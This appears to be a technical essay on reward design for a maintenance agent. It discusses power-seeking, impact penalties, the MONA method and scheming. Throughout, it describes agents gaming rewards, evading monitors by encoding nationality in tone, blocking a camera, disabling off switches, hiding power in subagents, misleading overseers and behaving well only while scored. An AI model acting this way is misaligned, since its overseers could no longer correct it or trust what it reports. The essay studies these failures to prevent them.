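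In one of his objections, he replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could accept this, but then designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or one could say that a clever agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also undermines the argument that agents will avoid shutdown.

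These are good reasons not to predict power-seeking from the theorems alone. They matter less once the designer has chosen a reward, because the designer can then check what that reward favours without counting reward functions. When the machine's full output is carried over, the maintenance agent gains 4 units by taking over instead of working carefully. The agent may still fail to learn to take over, but the designer has given it an incentive to do so.

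Some rewards also increase directly with the number of states the agent can reach. The basic future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues averages the agent's best achievable value over every possible goal state, which is almost the definition of power. Its uniform prior gives every state the same weight, so an agent that maximised it could well choose Dreamland over a factory if Dreamland had many more states. Their corrected version gives credit only for what an idle reference agent could also have achieved. This limit does more to remove the incentive for power than replacing rewards with penalties would.

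### Caps matter more than signs

Whether an end-state score encourages power-seeking does not depend simply on whether it rewards good end states or penalizes bad ones, as the maintenance example shows. The end state is worth 0 after the shortcut, 10 after careful work or no work, and 15 after the takeover. The table adds four different end-state scores to the rewards of 10, 8 and 7 that the plans earn during the visit.

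| End-state score | Shortcut | Careful work | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equal to the full value | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Reward capped at 10 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Penalty for falling below 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Penalty for falling below 15 | −5 | 3 | 7 |

The two middle rows rank the plans in the same order because, for any value V and cap b,

$$\min(V, b) = b - \max(b - V,\, 0)$$

The capped reward is the penalty plus a constant. If every episode has the same length, the agent receives that constant whatever it does, so the constant can't affect its choice. The top and bottom rows also differ by a constant, 15, and the takeover scores highest in both.

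The agent's incentive to take control depends on where the score stops rising. If a designer penalises any shortfall from the best possible output, the agent can avoid 5 units of penalty by taking control, even though the score consists only of penalties. If the score stops rising at 10, the extra output from a takeover earns nothing. The cap does not have to be exact, since careful work scores highest in this example for any cap between 2 and 11. With a lower cap the agent takes the shortcut, and with a higher one it takes over.

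A cap removes only the part of power's appeal that comes from the end state. The takeover would still rank first if it earned 9 units during the visit.

### When the agent can put off the end

The sign does matter if the agent can choose when the episode ends. Suppose the agent collects 10 units for the shortcut and then delays finishing. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 postponed by ten steps counts as 3.5, so the shortcut totals 6.5 instead of 0. After a 16-step delay, the penalty counts as about 1.9 and the shortcut totals 8.1, slightly more than careful work. An agent that expects a penalty at the end also has a reason to stop people from ending the visit, much like an agent that avoids an off switch.

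With a capped reward, the agent gains nothing by delaying, because the shortcut's end state is worth 0 whenever the episode ends and delay reduces the reward for careful work. However, the agent may now finish too soon. If careful work took six steps and earned all 8 units on completion, the agent would value the job and its end state at 0.9⁶ × (8 + 10), or about 9.6, but could get 10 by leaving immediately. Under the penalty, leaving immediately earns nothing, so the agent does the job.

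The mathematics of reward shaping explains both effects. Designers use shaping to speed up learning by giving an agent extra reward for progress. They assign each state a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

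Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards of this form can leave the best policy unchanged. Grześ showed in 2017 that they can change it when the potential is not zero at the end of an episode. This is because the final potential in the sum depends on what the agent did, while the starting potential is the same for every plan.

A non-zero potential at the end is a mistake in ordinary shaping, but a designer who scores the end state adds one on purpose so that the agent prefers some end states to others. If the designer then adds a constant b to every potential, each plan's total changes by b(γᵀ − 1). With a fixed T, this change is the same for every plan, so the ranking stays the same. If the agent controls T, a positive b gives it a reason to finish early and a negative b gives it a reason to wait.

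Scoring the machine at a fixed time removes both incentives. The designer could also multiply the penalty by 1/γ for each step of delay, which would exactly cancel the discount.

### Control as a way to prevent losses

Even a penalty measured from the do-nothing value can reward control if something else might damage the machine. Suppose outsiders ruin it 20 per cent of the time unless the agent takes over. Damage costs 10 units, so careful work loses 2 on average and totals 6. The takeover prevents the damage and still totals 7. If the chance of damage is p, careful work totals 8 − 10p, so the takeover scores higher whenever p is above 10 per cent.

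The penalty's baseline of 10 is wrong because an untouched machine is worth that much only if nobody ruins it. Outsiders would ruin it one time in five whether or not the agent had visited, so doing nothing is worth 8 on average. With a baseline of 8, careful work has no shortfall, and the totals return to 8 for careful work and 7 for the takeover.

This correction depends on a good estimate of the risk. Careful work ranks first only if the designer sets the value of doing nothing below 9. A designer whose data included no vandalism would set that value at 10, and the penalty would favour the takeover.

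Comparing averages can also hide harm the agent causes. Suppose an agent keeps outsiders away but clumsily ruins the machine one time in five. The machine is worth 8 on average, the same as if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gets no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues propose matching chance events, which would penalise the clumsy agent. In 16 per cent of cases, that agent ruins a machine that outsiders would have spared, so its average penalty is 1.6. The totals for careful work and the ordinary takeover stay at 8 and 7. But matching needs a simulator, whereas comparing averages requires only an estimate of the risk.

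### Penalising gains in ability

A designer can go further than a cap and make gains in power costly. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalises any change in what the agent could achieve, whether up or down. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

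Each i is an auxiliary reward function, a goal that the agent uses to measure the effects of its actions but does not pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the return the agent could get on that goal after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for a step. Dividing by the sum in the denominator keeps the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

The auxiliary reward functions can be random, and five were enough in the experiments. The method relies on the idea that most goals depend on the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the goal the designer actually intended.

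A simple version for the maintenance agent subtracts the difference between the end state's value and 10. The penalties are 10 for the shortcut, 0 for careful work and 5 for the takeover, leaving totals of 0, 8 and 2. To come first, the takeover would have to earn more than 13 units during the visit, compared with more than 8 under a cap. The method also helps when the designer has overlooked the outsiders, because careful work still beats the takeover by 6 to 2 with the mistaken baseline of 10.

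The disadvantage is that the penalty also applies to useful gains. If the machine is broken when the agent arrives, repairing it raises its value from 0 to 10 and incurs a penalty of 10. If the repair earns 8 units, the total is −2, so the agent would leave the machine broken unless the designer weakened the penalty.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains because designers need to be able to correct an agent that has the wrong reward. If the agent expects someone to switch it off, avoiding the shutdown counts as a large gain in ability, because it can't pursue any of the auxiliary goals once it is off. A penalty only on losses would not discourage the agent from hiding or disabling the switch.

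### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. In one, the quickest push traps a crate in a corner. In another, the agent can bump into a person on the way to its goal. In a third, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch. It can't reach its goal in time without disabling it, so the best outcome is to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished. The last two worlds test whether the penalty itself creates unwanted incentives, by checking whether the agent puts a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or stops a pallet unrelated to its task.

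| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, no planning model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
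| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The version that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test, as expected. The version without a planning model also failed, because it greatly underestimated the effect of disabling the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it at once is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing for one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the formula assumes that the agent would disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1. It should have been the full value of staying on, which is 250 at the experiments' setting of γ = 0.996.

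The full version uses a model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps. The model predicts that the agent would be switched off, so the penalty becomes large.

Attainable utility preservation can also make an agent avoid finishing its task. Finishing ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so it incurs the full penalty of λ. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, finishing earns 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the usual setting of λ = 0.67, but it is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never reaches the goal. Raising λ to discourage takeovers may therefore make the agent prolong the episode.

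### A larger test of side effects

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) using SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward by maintaining grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. This reward doesn't depend on green cells, so the researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of the episode with the pattern they would have formed without the agent.

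Learning a value function for many random goals would have taken too much data. The researchers instead used a single auxiliary reward, which they got by training a neural network to compress what the agent saw during random play into one number. The table compares the method with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO |
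| Remove red cells | about 75% | About the same |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns, new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, a penalty based on one arbitrary goal worked. The researchers suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the achievable value of most goals. They also suggest that the penalty may have acted as a shaping reward, since the agent learned faster once the penalty began.

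Agents trained with a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state caused fewer side effects on some tasks but earned less reward. They usually earned no reward on the task with random yellow cells, where the world changes by itself. The researchers tested all the agents on the levels they had trained on, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would perform on new ones. When the researchers raised λ well above its usual value of 0.1, the agent stopped moving.

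SafeLife measures damage to patterns, and these tasks had no operators to lock out or off switch to disable. The evidence that attainable utility preservation discourages an agent from gaining power comes mainly from the off-switch grid world, where the agent had an accurate model of what would happen next.

### Power held by a second agent

The penalty measures what the agent itself could do. Stuart Armstrong objects that an agent could therefore build a second agent, or subagent, to hold power on its behalf. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how this can undermine such penalties. The subagent could arrange things so that the original agent's actions barely affect its own prospects. The original agent could then do nothing and incur no further penalty, while the subagent pursued the task without restriction.

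In the maintenance example, the agent might install a subagent, a program that runs the machine at 1.5 units a step but lets the agent itself get no more out of it than before. The agent's measured ability stays at 10, so the takeover's total rises from 2 to 7. This is the same total as under a cap, and still less than the 8 units for careful work. But the subagent has removed the extra protection that came from penalising gains, so a takeover that earned 9 units during the visit would again rank first.

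Penalties that apply only to losses, such as relative reachability, don't have this particular weakness. They don't discourage gains, so the agent has no need to hide its power in a subagent.

Building the subagent might itself incur a penalty. If one of the auxiliary rewards is the agent's own task reward, installing a program that will do the task better raises the return the agent can expect even if it does nothing afterwards, and the formula penalizes that gain. But the penalty applies only while the agent is building the program, which can then earn reward indefinitely. Whether the penalty is large enough to deter the agent depends on λ, the discount factor and how well the agent's model predicts what the program will do.

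A score based on what other people can still do is harder to evade in this way. The designer listed ten things the operators might want to do with the machine, and after the takeover they could start only five. They would still lose the other five if a program installed by the agent held the controls instead of the agent.

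## Can an overseer's forecast stand in for the real later consequences?

A list of things the operators might want to do protects only what the designer thought to include. The designer could instead ask an overseer to estimate, as the agent takes each action, how useful or harmful it will turn out to be. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each action's score is its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast, and nothing that happens afterwards changes it. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written formula or another AI model.

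Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Some hacks need several steps, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose the maintenance agent copies an operator's password early in its visit and uses it an hour later to take over the controls. Ordinary training reinforces the copying because of the reward that follows. MONA rewards the copying only if the overseer thinks it is useful.

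### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in a state is the one with the highest total of present and later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:}\quad & \max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T \right] \\
\text{MONA:}\quad & \max_{a_i}\; \left( r^I_i + r^A_i \right)
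\end{aligned}$$

Here aᵢ is the action at step i, r^I is its immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's approval. To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard learning algorithm.

The second line looks much like the learning target r + γV(s′), which carries value past a time limit. But a critic learns V from rewards the agent actually received in earlier episodes, whereas r^A is the overseer's judgment of the action.

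In the experiments, the forecasts covered later steps of the same episode, but an overseer could equally forecast what will happen after the episode ends. A variant of the method, which is closer to the maintenance visit, trains the agent on the task reward from the next M steps plus the overseer's forecast at the end of them. If M covers the whole visit, the overseer scores the end state. Rewards after those steps then have no direct weight, but training again rewards hacks that fit within M steps.

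### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the method with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could earn more reward by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram with one decision, it has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through the variable, to something that counts towards its reward.

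Theorem 3.1 applies this test to an action aᵢ, with sᵢ standing for the state the action produces:

| Training | Control incentive on | No control incentive on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All states sᵢ to s_T and all rewards rᵢ to r_T | |
| MONA | The state sᵢ, its immediate reward and its approval | Later states sᵢ₊₁ to s_T and later rewards rᵢ₊₁ to r_T |

The proof depends on which rewards count towards an action's score. In ordinary training, the action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and every state along the way yields a reward that counts. With MONA, later rewards neither count towards the score nor affect anything that does, so every path from the action to a reward that counts ends after one step.

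The agent still has a reason to control the approval it receives, so it can gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The theorem also covers only the agent's incentives, so an agent could still find a multi-step hack by chance if every step earned approval, or bring the habit from earlier training. Whether approval training gives an agent long-term goals of its own is a separate question.

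### Why the overseer must not wait and see

The theorem's diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out before scoring an action, that arrow appears, and the agent again has a reason to control what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the forecast, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | Main weakness |
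|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after it | The agent can learn only steps that the overseer could follow up |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | The agent can learn only steps whose point the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly without mentioning it |
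| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Running a replica's clock forward by a month would show which records an expiry setting deletes. But, as with the simulator methods, the agent would also earn reward for anything that merely made the data look right a month later.

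### Tests that are too easy

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two were language-model tasks, which had two steps each and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each of them, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier step.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another Gemini model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The model's reward depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten models with each method.

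With ordinary training, models learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes giving every test in a set the same answer, so code could pass without solving the problem. These models earned more measured reward than the MONA models but did worse on high-quality held-out tests. The MONA models also tried easy tests during training, but they received no reward in the first step for making the second step easier.

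The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems well, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They think this affected what it explored and learned.

### Hidden nationality

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model earned 1 for the rewarded decision and lost 1 for any other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

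Across five training runs, ordinary training produced models that scored above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. These models had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite. One rewrite described a Welsh applicant's loan as small compared with her income. The rewrite for an English applicant with identical finances stressed how little money she had left each year. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the models' reward fell sharply. The MONA models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

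In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinarily trained model still left nationality out of its rewrites and hid it in the tone. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Because the monitor was supposed to act as the overseer's approval, this task provides good evidence for the short horizon but little evidence about the value of the forecast.

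### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to score only once. But it can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer by first calculating the best policy for a corrected reward, which penalises every box after the first. Its approval was the value that this policy would go on to collect. The agent pushed in a single box, as intended, when its horizon was one step, but learned to block the camera when its horizon was longer.

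They also trained neural networks with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates in the first two columns below from the data they released, so those columns are not an independent replication. The last column shows Heath's own experiment.

| | Ordinary PPO | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
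| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

Ordinary PPO probably produces the hack less reliably than its figure suggests. Farquhar and colleagues plotted the highest-reward run of three, and in one of the other two the agent never learned to block the camera.

In a further test, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. The agent already used the hack when training began, so the short horizon can't have worked here only by keeping the agent from discovering it.

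A fourth environment, a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers had expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude, but the bidders never did so consistently, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

### When the forecast is poor

Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in the camera world. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. But a designer would not normally know how many steps the easiest hack takes, and would have to guess cautiously.

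With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to complete its task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. The short horizon keeps the agent from hacking, and the overseer's forecast mainly helps it complete the task within that horizon.

Heath replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples. One simple model predicted the probability of the intended behaviour and another the probability of hacking, and the agent's reward was the first minus the second. The best run produced no hacking, but the agent did its job only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The experiment shows that learned approval is hard to get right, but not whether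 hacking would return with longer training.

### When the forecast depends on the outcome

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tested an overseer that uses results instead of a prediction. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model, one that no longer learned, and used the outcome of the copy's decision as the approval. This seems safe because the agent can't coordinate with its own later self.

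The hacking came back anyway, because the agent learned to write more positive or negative summaries depending on the applicant's nationality, and the frozen model responded to the tone without being trained to. Changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decision. Although the agent was still optimising only one step, the short horizon did not prevent this because the approval already included the later result.

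The same could happen after a maintenance visit. If the overseer scored the visit by the next month's output, an agent that had secretly taken over the controls would receive a high score, and the overseer would have approved the takeover without considering it.

### Persuading the overseer

An overseer who only makes predictions can still misjudge the action they are scoring. In the service report, the agent could describe its takeover as a security upgrade, and the overseer might forecast higher output and approve. This hack takes a single step, so MONA does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent might explain its action before the overseer scores it, but they acknowledge that explanations could make such hacks more likely.

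The method does discourage slow manipulation. An agent might behave perfectly for ten visits so that the operators trust it enough to approve a dangerous request on the eleventh. Training would not reinforce the good behaviour for leading to that approval, because later approvals don't count towards the reward for earlier actions.

A step should therefore be small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage in it. The second condition is hard to meet for an agent that uses tools, since a single command can delete a database. Even in the test-writing task, the agent could cheat in one step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and recommend combining MONA with other methods that help people judge an AI's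 work.

### Forecast or experience

Suppose again that the shortcut wears out a bearing, which soon breaks and leaves the machine worthless. The table takes the value of the end state from four sources and adds it to the 10, 8 and 7 units that the plans earn during the visit.

| Source of the end state's value | Shortcut | Careful work | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function learned from later output, including breakdowns | 10 | 18 | 22 |
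| Overseer who foresees the breakdown and rejects the takeover | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Overseer who doesn't know about the bearing | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| Overseer who takes the takeover for an upgrade | 10 | 18 | 22 |

A value function learned from real outcomes can detect damage that nobody anticipated, if its data include it, but it also gives credit for the takeover. An overseer can withhold that credit simply because they don't want a takeover. An engineer who understands bearings can predict the failure without having seen this machine break. But if the engineer misses the wear, the agent gets no penalty and takes the shortcut. MONA gives the agent a reason to leave the machine in a condition that looks good to the overseer, so it protects the machine only as far as the overseer's judgement is sound.

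An overseer can learn from a breakdown and lower the forecast for worn bearings at the next visit, and a person can still explain that forecast. If the designer instead fitted a model to the output that followed earlier visits and used its predictions as the approval, the model would amount to a learned value function and would reward takeovers too.

The short horizon can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the value the best policy would later collect. The agent does at least as well as a human expert if the approval equals the value the expert would collect after the agent's action, because the agent can improve on the expert's choice at each step. But an overseer can only estimate these values, and will undervalue a good move whose purpose they don't understand.

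Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a mistake and later called it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move. In Go, giving up such moves would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is unreliable, a plan nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may only exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer can't tell which. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought it was not yet worth giving up the brilliant plans to avoid the exploits, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

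A designer could combine the two sources by using whichever value is lower. For the shortcut, careful work and the takeover, the learned values are 0, 10 and 15, and the overseer who missed the worn bearing forecasts 10, 10 and 0. The end states would therefore be worth 0, 10 and 0. Careful work would score highest, with 18 units against 10 for the shortcut and 7 for the takeover, because the learned value would lower the shortcut's score and the overseer's forecast would lower the takeover's. However, the agent would again have some reason to influence later outcomes, since damage that never showed up in the data would not lower its score.

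## Does valuing later states give an AI goals that reach beyond the episode?

A learned value and an overseer's forecast both reward an agent for looking after a machine it is about to leave. An agent trained on either might come to care about the machine's future for its own sake. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why such goals could be dangerous. He says an AI is scheming if it performs well in training to gain power later. If good performance is an effective route to power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate an AI to perform well. But each of those goals must concern something after the episode, because an AI that cares only about the present episode has no use for power gained later.

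### What training feedback can reach

Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the stretch of time after an action within which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. Only consequences that can affect the model's training updates fall inside it. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because nothing that happens in August can affect an update made in June.

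Engineers usually use "episode" to mean a natural unit of work, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, which Carlsmith calls the "intuitive episode". This often matches the span over which training pushes the model to optimize, since engineers tend to give the reward and reset the environment at the end of the unit, but the two can differ. For example, a language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, but as Carlsmith understands it, training also pushes the model to do some of the work for later tokens in advance. An engineer who called each token an episode would wrongly conclude that training never pushed the model to think ahead.

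The basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training doesn't directly push models towards them. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It can ignore everything after that without losing any reward, and if it gives up coins now to get more next week, training penalises it. Carlsmith thinks this argument applies equally to five-minute and year-long episodes, since no training on Earth could punish a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

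The model could still learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. That goal leads to much the same behaviour within the ten minutes. Training might favour it because it is simpler, or might fail to remove it because training leaves some imperfections. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but produced some people who care about the next trillion years.

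### Checks, learned values and forecasts

The methods for making an agent careful differ in how far their feedback reaches.

| Source of the end state's score | What the feedback responds to | Incentivized episode |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the end state | The machine's condition when the agent stops | The visit |
| Value learned from real later output | The machine's output after the agent's visits | The visit and the period of later output that the designer records |
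| Overseer's forecast | What the overseer believes when scoring | The visit |

When a tester's check affects the reward, the length of the incentivized episode depends on when the check happens. If the tester inspects the machine again a month later and adjusts the reward, the incentivized episode is a month longer, even though the visit still lasts an hour.

A learned value also lengthens the incentivized episode, though less obviously, because the critic scores each visit before the later output arrives. Suppose the agent takes a shortcut that wears out a bearing in March, and the critic learns from the breakdown in April. The agent then gets less reward for the same shortcut in May, so a consequence that came weeks after the action has changed its training. If the critic had instead learned from other people's machines and then stopped learning, the learned value would work like a forecast,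 and nothing this agent caused after a visit could affect its feedback.

Rewarding an agent based on a forecast keeps the incentivized episode short, but it may still favor an agent that cares about the long run. In Carlsmith's example, a company wants an AI to increase its long-term profit but can't wait years to score each decision, so it rewards decisions that look likely to raise profit. If the company judges well enough, the AI that earns the most reward may be one that really pursues long-term profit. Carlsmith accepts that training then directly pushes the AI towards a long-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because it concerns consequences that come too late to affect the feedback, though he admits that the term is hard to define precisely.

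A designer can also tie forecasts to the truth through a series of short steps. *Recursive forecasting* proposes this for AIs that care only about reward they will receive soon. To forecast a November election, the AI predicts in August what it will predict in September, predicts in September what it will forecast in October, and forecasts the result in October. Each prediction is scored against the next, and the October forecast is scored against the result. No prediction waits more than a month for its score, yet the best strategy at every step is to forecast the election accurately. Arun, who wrote the paper, warns that the method becomes much less reliable if another AI trains against the forecasts, because that AI could learn to tamper with the measurements. A designer who used such a chain to score a maintenance agent would run this risk.

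### Carlsmith's worry about forecasts

Carlsmith gives two main reasons to think that rewarding predicted long-term results could produce a schemer. The first is that training gets the model used to reasoning about distant consequences and makes it better at predicting them, and the model may start to value some of them. He has a similar but weaker worry about long episodes. When the reward is based on a forecast, the model can learn to think past the end of the episode, as far ahead as the overseer looks.

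The other reason is that an overseer can't easily tell long-term goals apart using forecasts. An overseer may judge that an AI's plan will make a company successful in three years without noticing that the plan will also harm outsiders. A reward based on what actually happened over the three years could reflect that harm. Similarly, two agents may do identical work on a machine during a visit, even if one wants to keep it useful to its operators and the other wants to keep it running whatever they decide. An overseer who sees only that work would approve of both.

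Carlsmith also gives a reason to worry less. Scheming is a form of training-gaming, which means trying to score well in training, for its own sake or as a means to something else, instead of simply doing the task. If the overseer judges long-term results well and is hard to manipulate, an AI that wants those results gains little from training-gaming. In his analogy, an employee whose supervisor can tell which work will lead to long-term profit may get better reviews by concentrating on profit than by thinking about the supervisor.

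This reassurance is strongest when the agent and the overseer want the same thing. An agent that wants the machine to last can service it well. But an agent that wants as much output as possible forever, and expects the overseer to reject a takeover, has a reason to work carefully while it is being scored and take over when nobody is scoring it. The designer must also have avoided another failure, in which the model learns only to please the overseer.

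### Two goals with the same reward

An agent that learns from end-state checks alone might end up wanting the machine to be intact when it stops, or wanting the machine to stay intact. During training, both goals lead to careful work and earn 8 units per visit, so the reward doesn't favor either.

The goals earn different rewards only when the agent can affect the machine's later condition in a way the check misses. Suppose greasing a hidden bearing lowers the agent's reward by half a unit. An agent that wants the machine to last greases the bearing and earns 7.5 units, while one that cares only about the check skips it and earns 8. Training therefore discourages the goal that leads to better maintenance. If an overseer understands bearings and adds a unit of reward for the grease, the agent that wants the machine to last loses nothing by greasing the bearing.

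An agent that understood its own training might skip the grease so that training would not change its goal, then start greasing bearings once training ended. The goal is harmless, but the agent would be reasoning like a schemer, because it would perform well in training so that it could pursue its goal later.

### A button that costs the next episode

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a test of whether an agent cares about later episodes. Pressing a button gives the agent 1 unit of reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that maximises only the current episode's reward presses the button every time, so it gets −9 in each episode after the first, whereas it would get 0 if it never pressed.

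The essay recommends building agents that reliably press a button for immediate reward, even when not pressing it would earn them more later. A deceptive agent makes the same trade as an agent that doesn't press the button, because it gives up immediate reward by behaving well in training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards.

The maintenance shortcut is also a button of this kind. It earns 2 more units than careful work and leaves a ruined machine for the next visit. If an agent avoids the shortcut because of its effect on the next visit, it already cares about something beyond the episode. A designer can't ask for this caution and also require that the agent never give up present reward for later reward.

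An immediate penalty can produce the same behaviour without making the agent care about later episodes. If pressing the button also carried an immediate penalty of 2 units, the agent would earn −1 in the present episode by pressing it, so even a short-sighted agent would not press it. End-state checks and forecasts work this way.

Refraining doesn't prove that an agent has a long-term goal, either. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that an agent might expect earlier versions of itself to have reasoned as it does. If it refrains, it loses 1 unit but can expect that its predecessor also refrained and spared it a loss of 10. An agent might also refrain because it doesn't know which step it is on. If pressing the button at any step takes 10 units from the agent at every step after the thousandth, the agent does better to refrain when it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that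 it is already past that step.

### Which algorithms learn to wait

The learning algorithm partly determines whether training teaches an agent to give up reward now for more reward in a later episode. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, cooperating or defecting at each step.

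| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a unit more reward at the current step and lowers the reward at the next step by a full unit. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agents were supposed to ignore the next step and defect.

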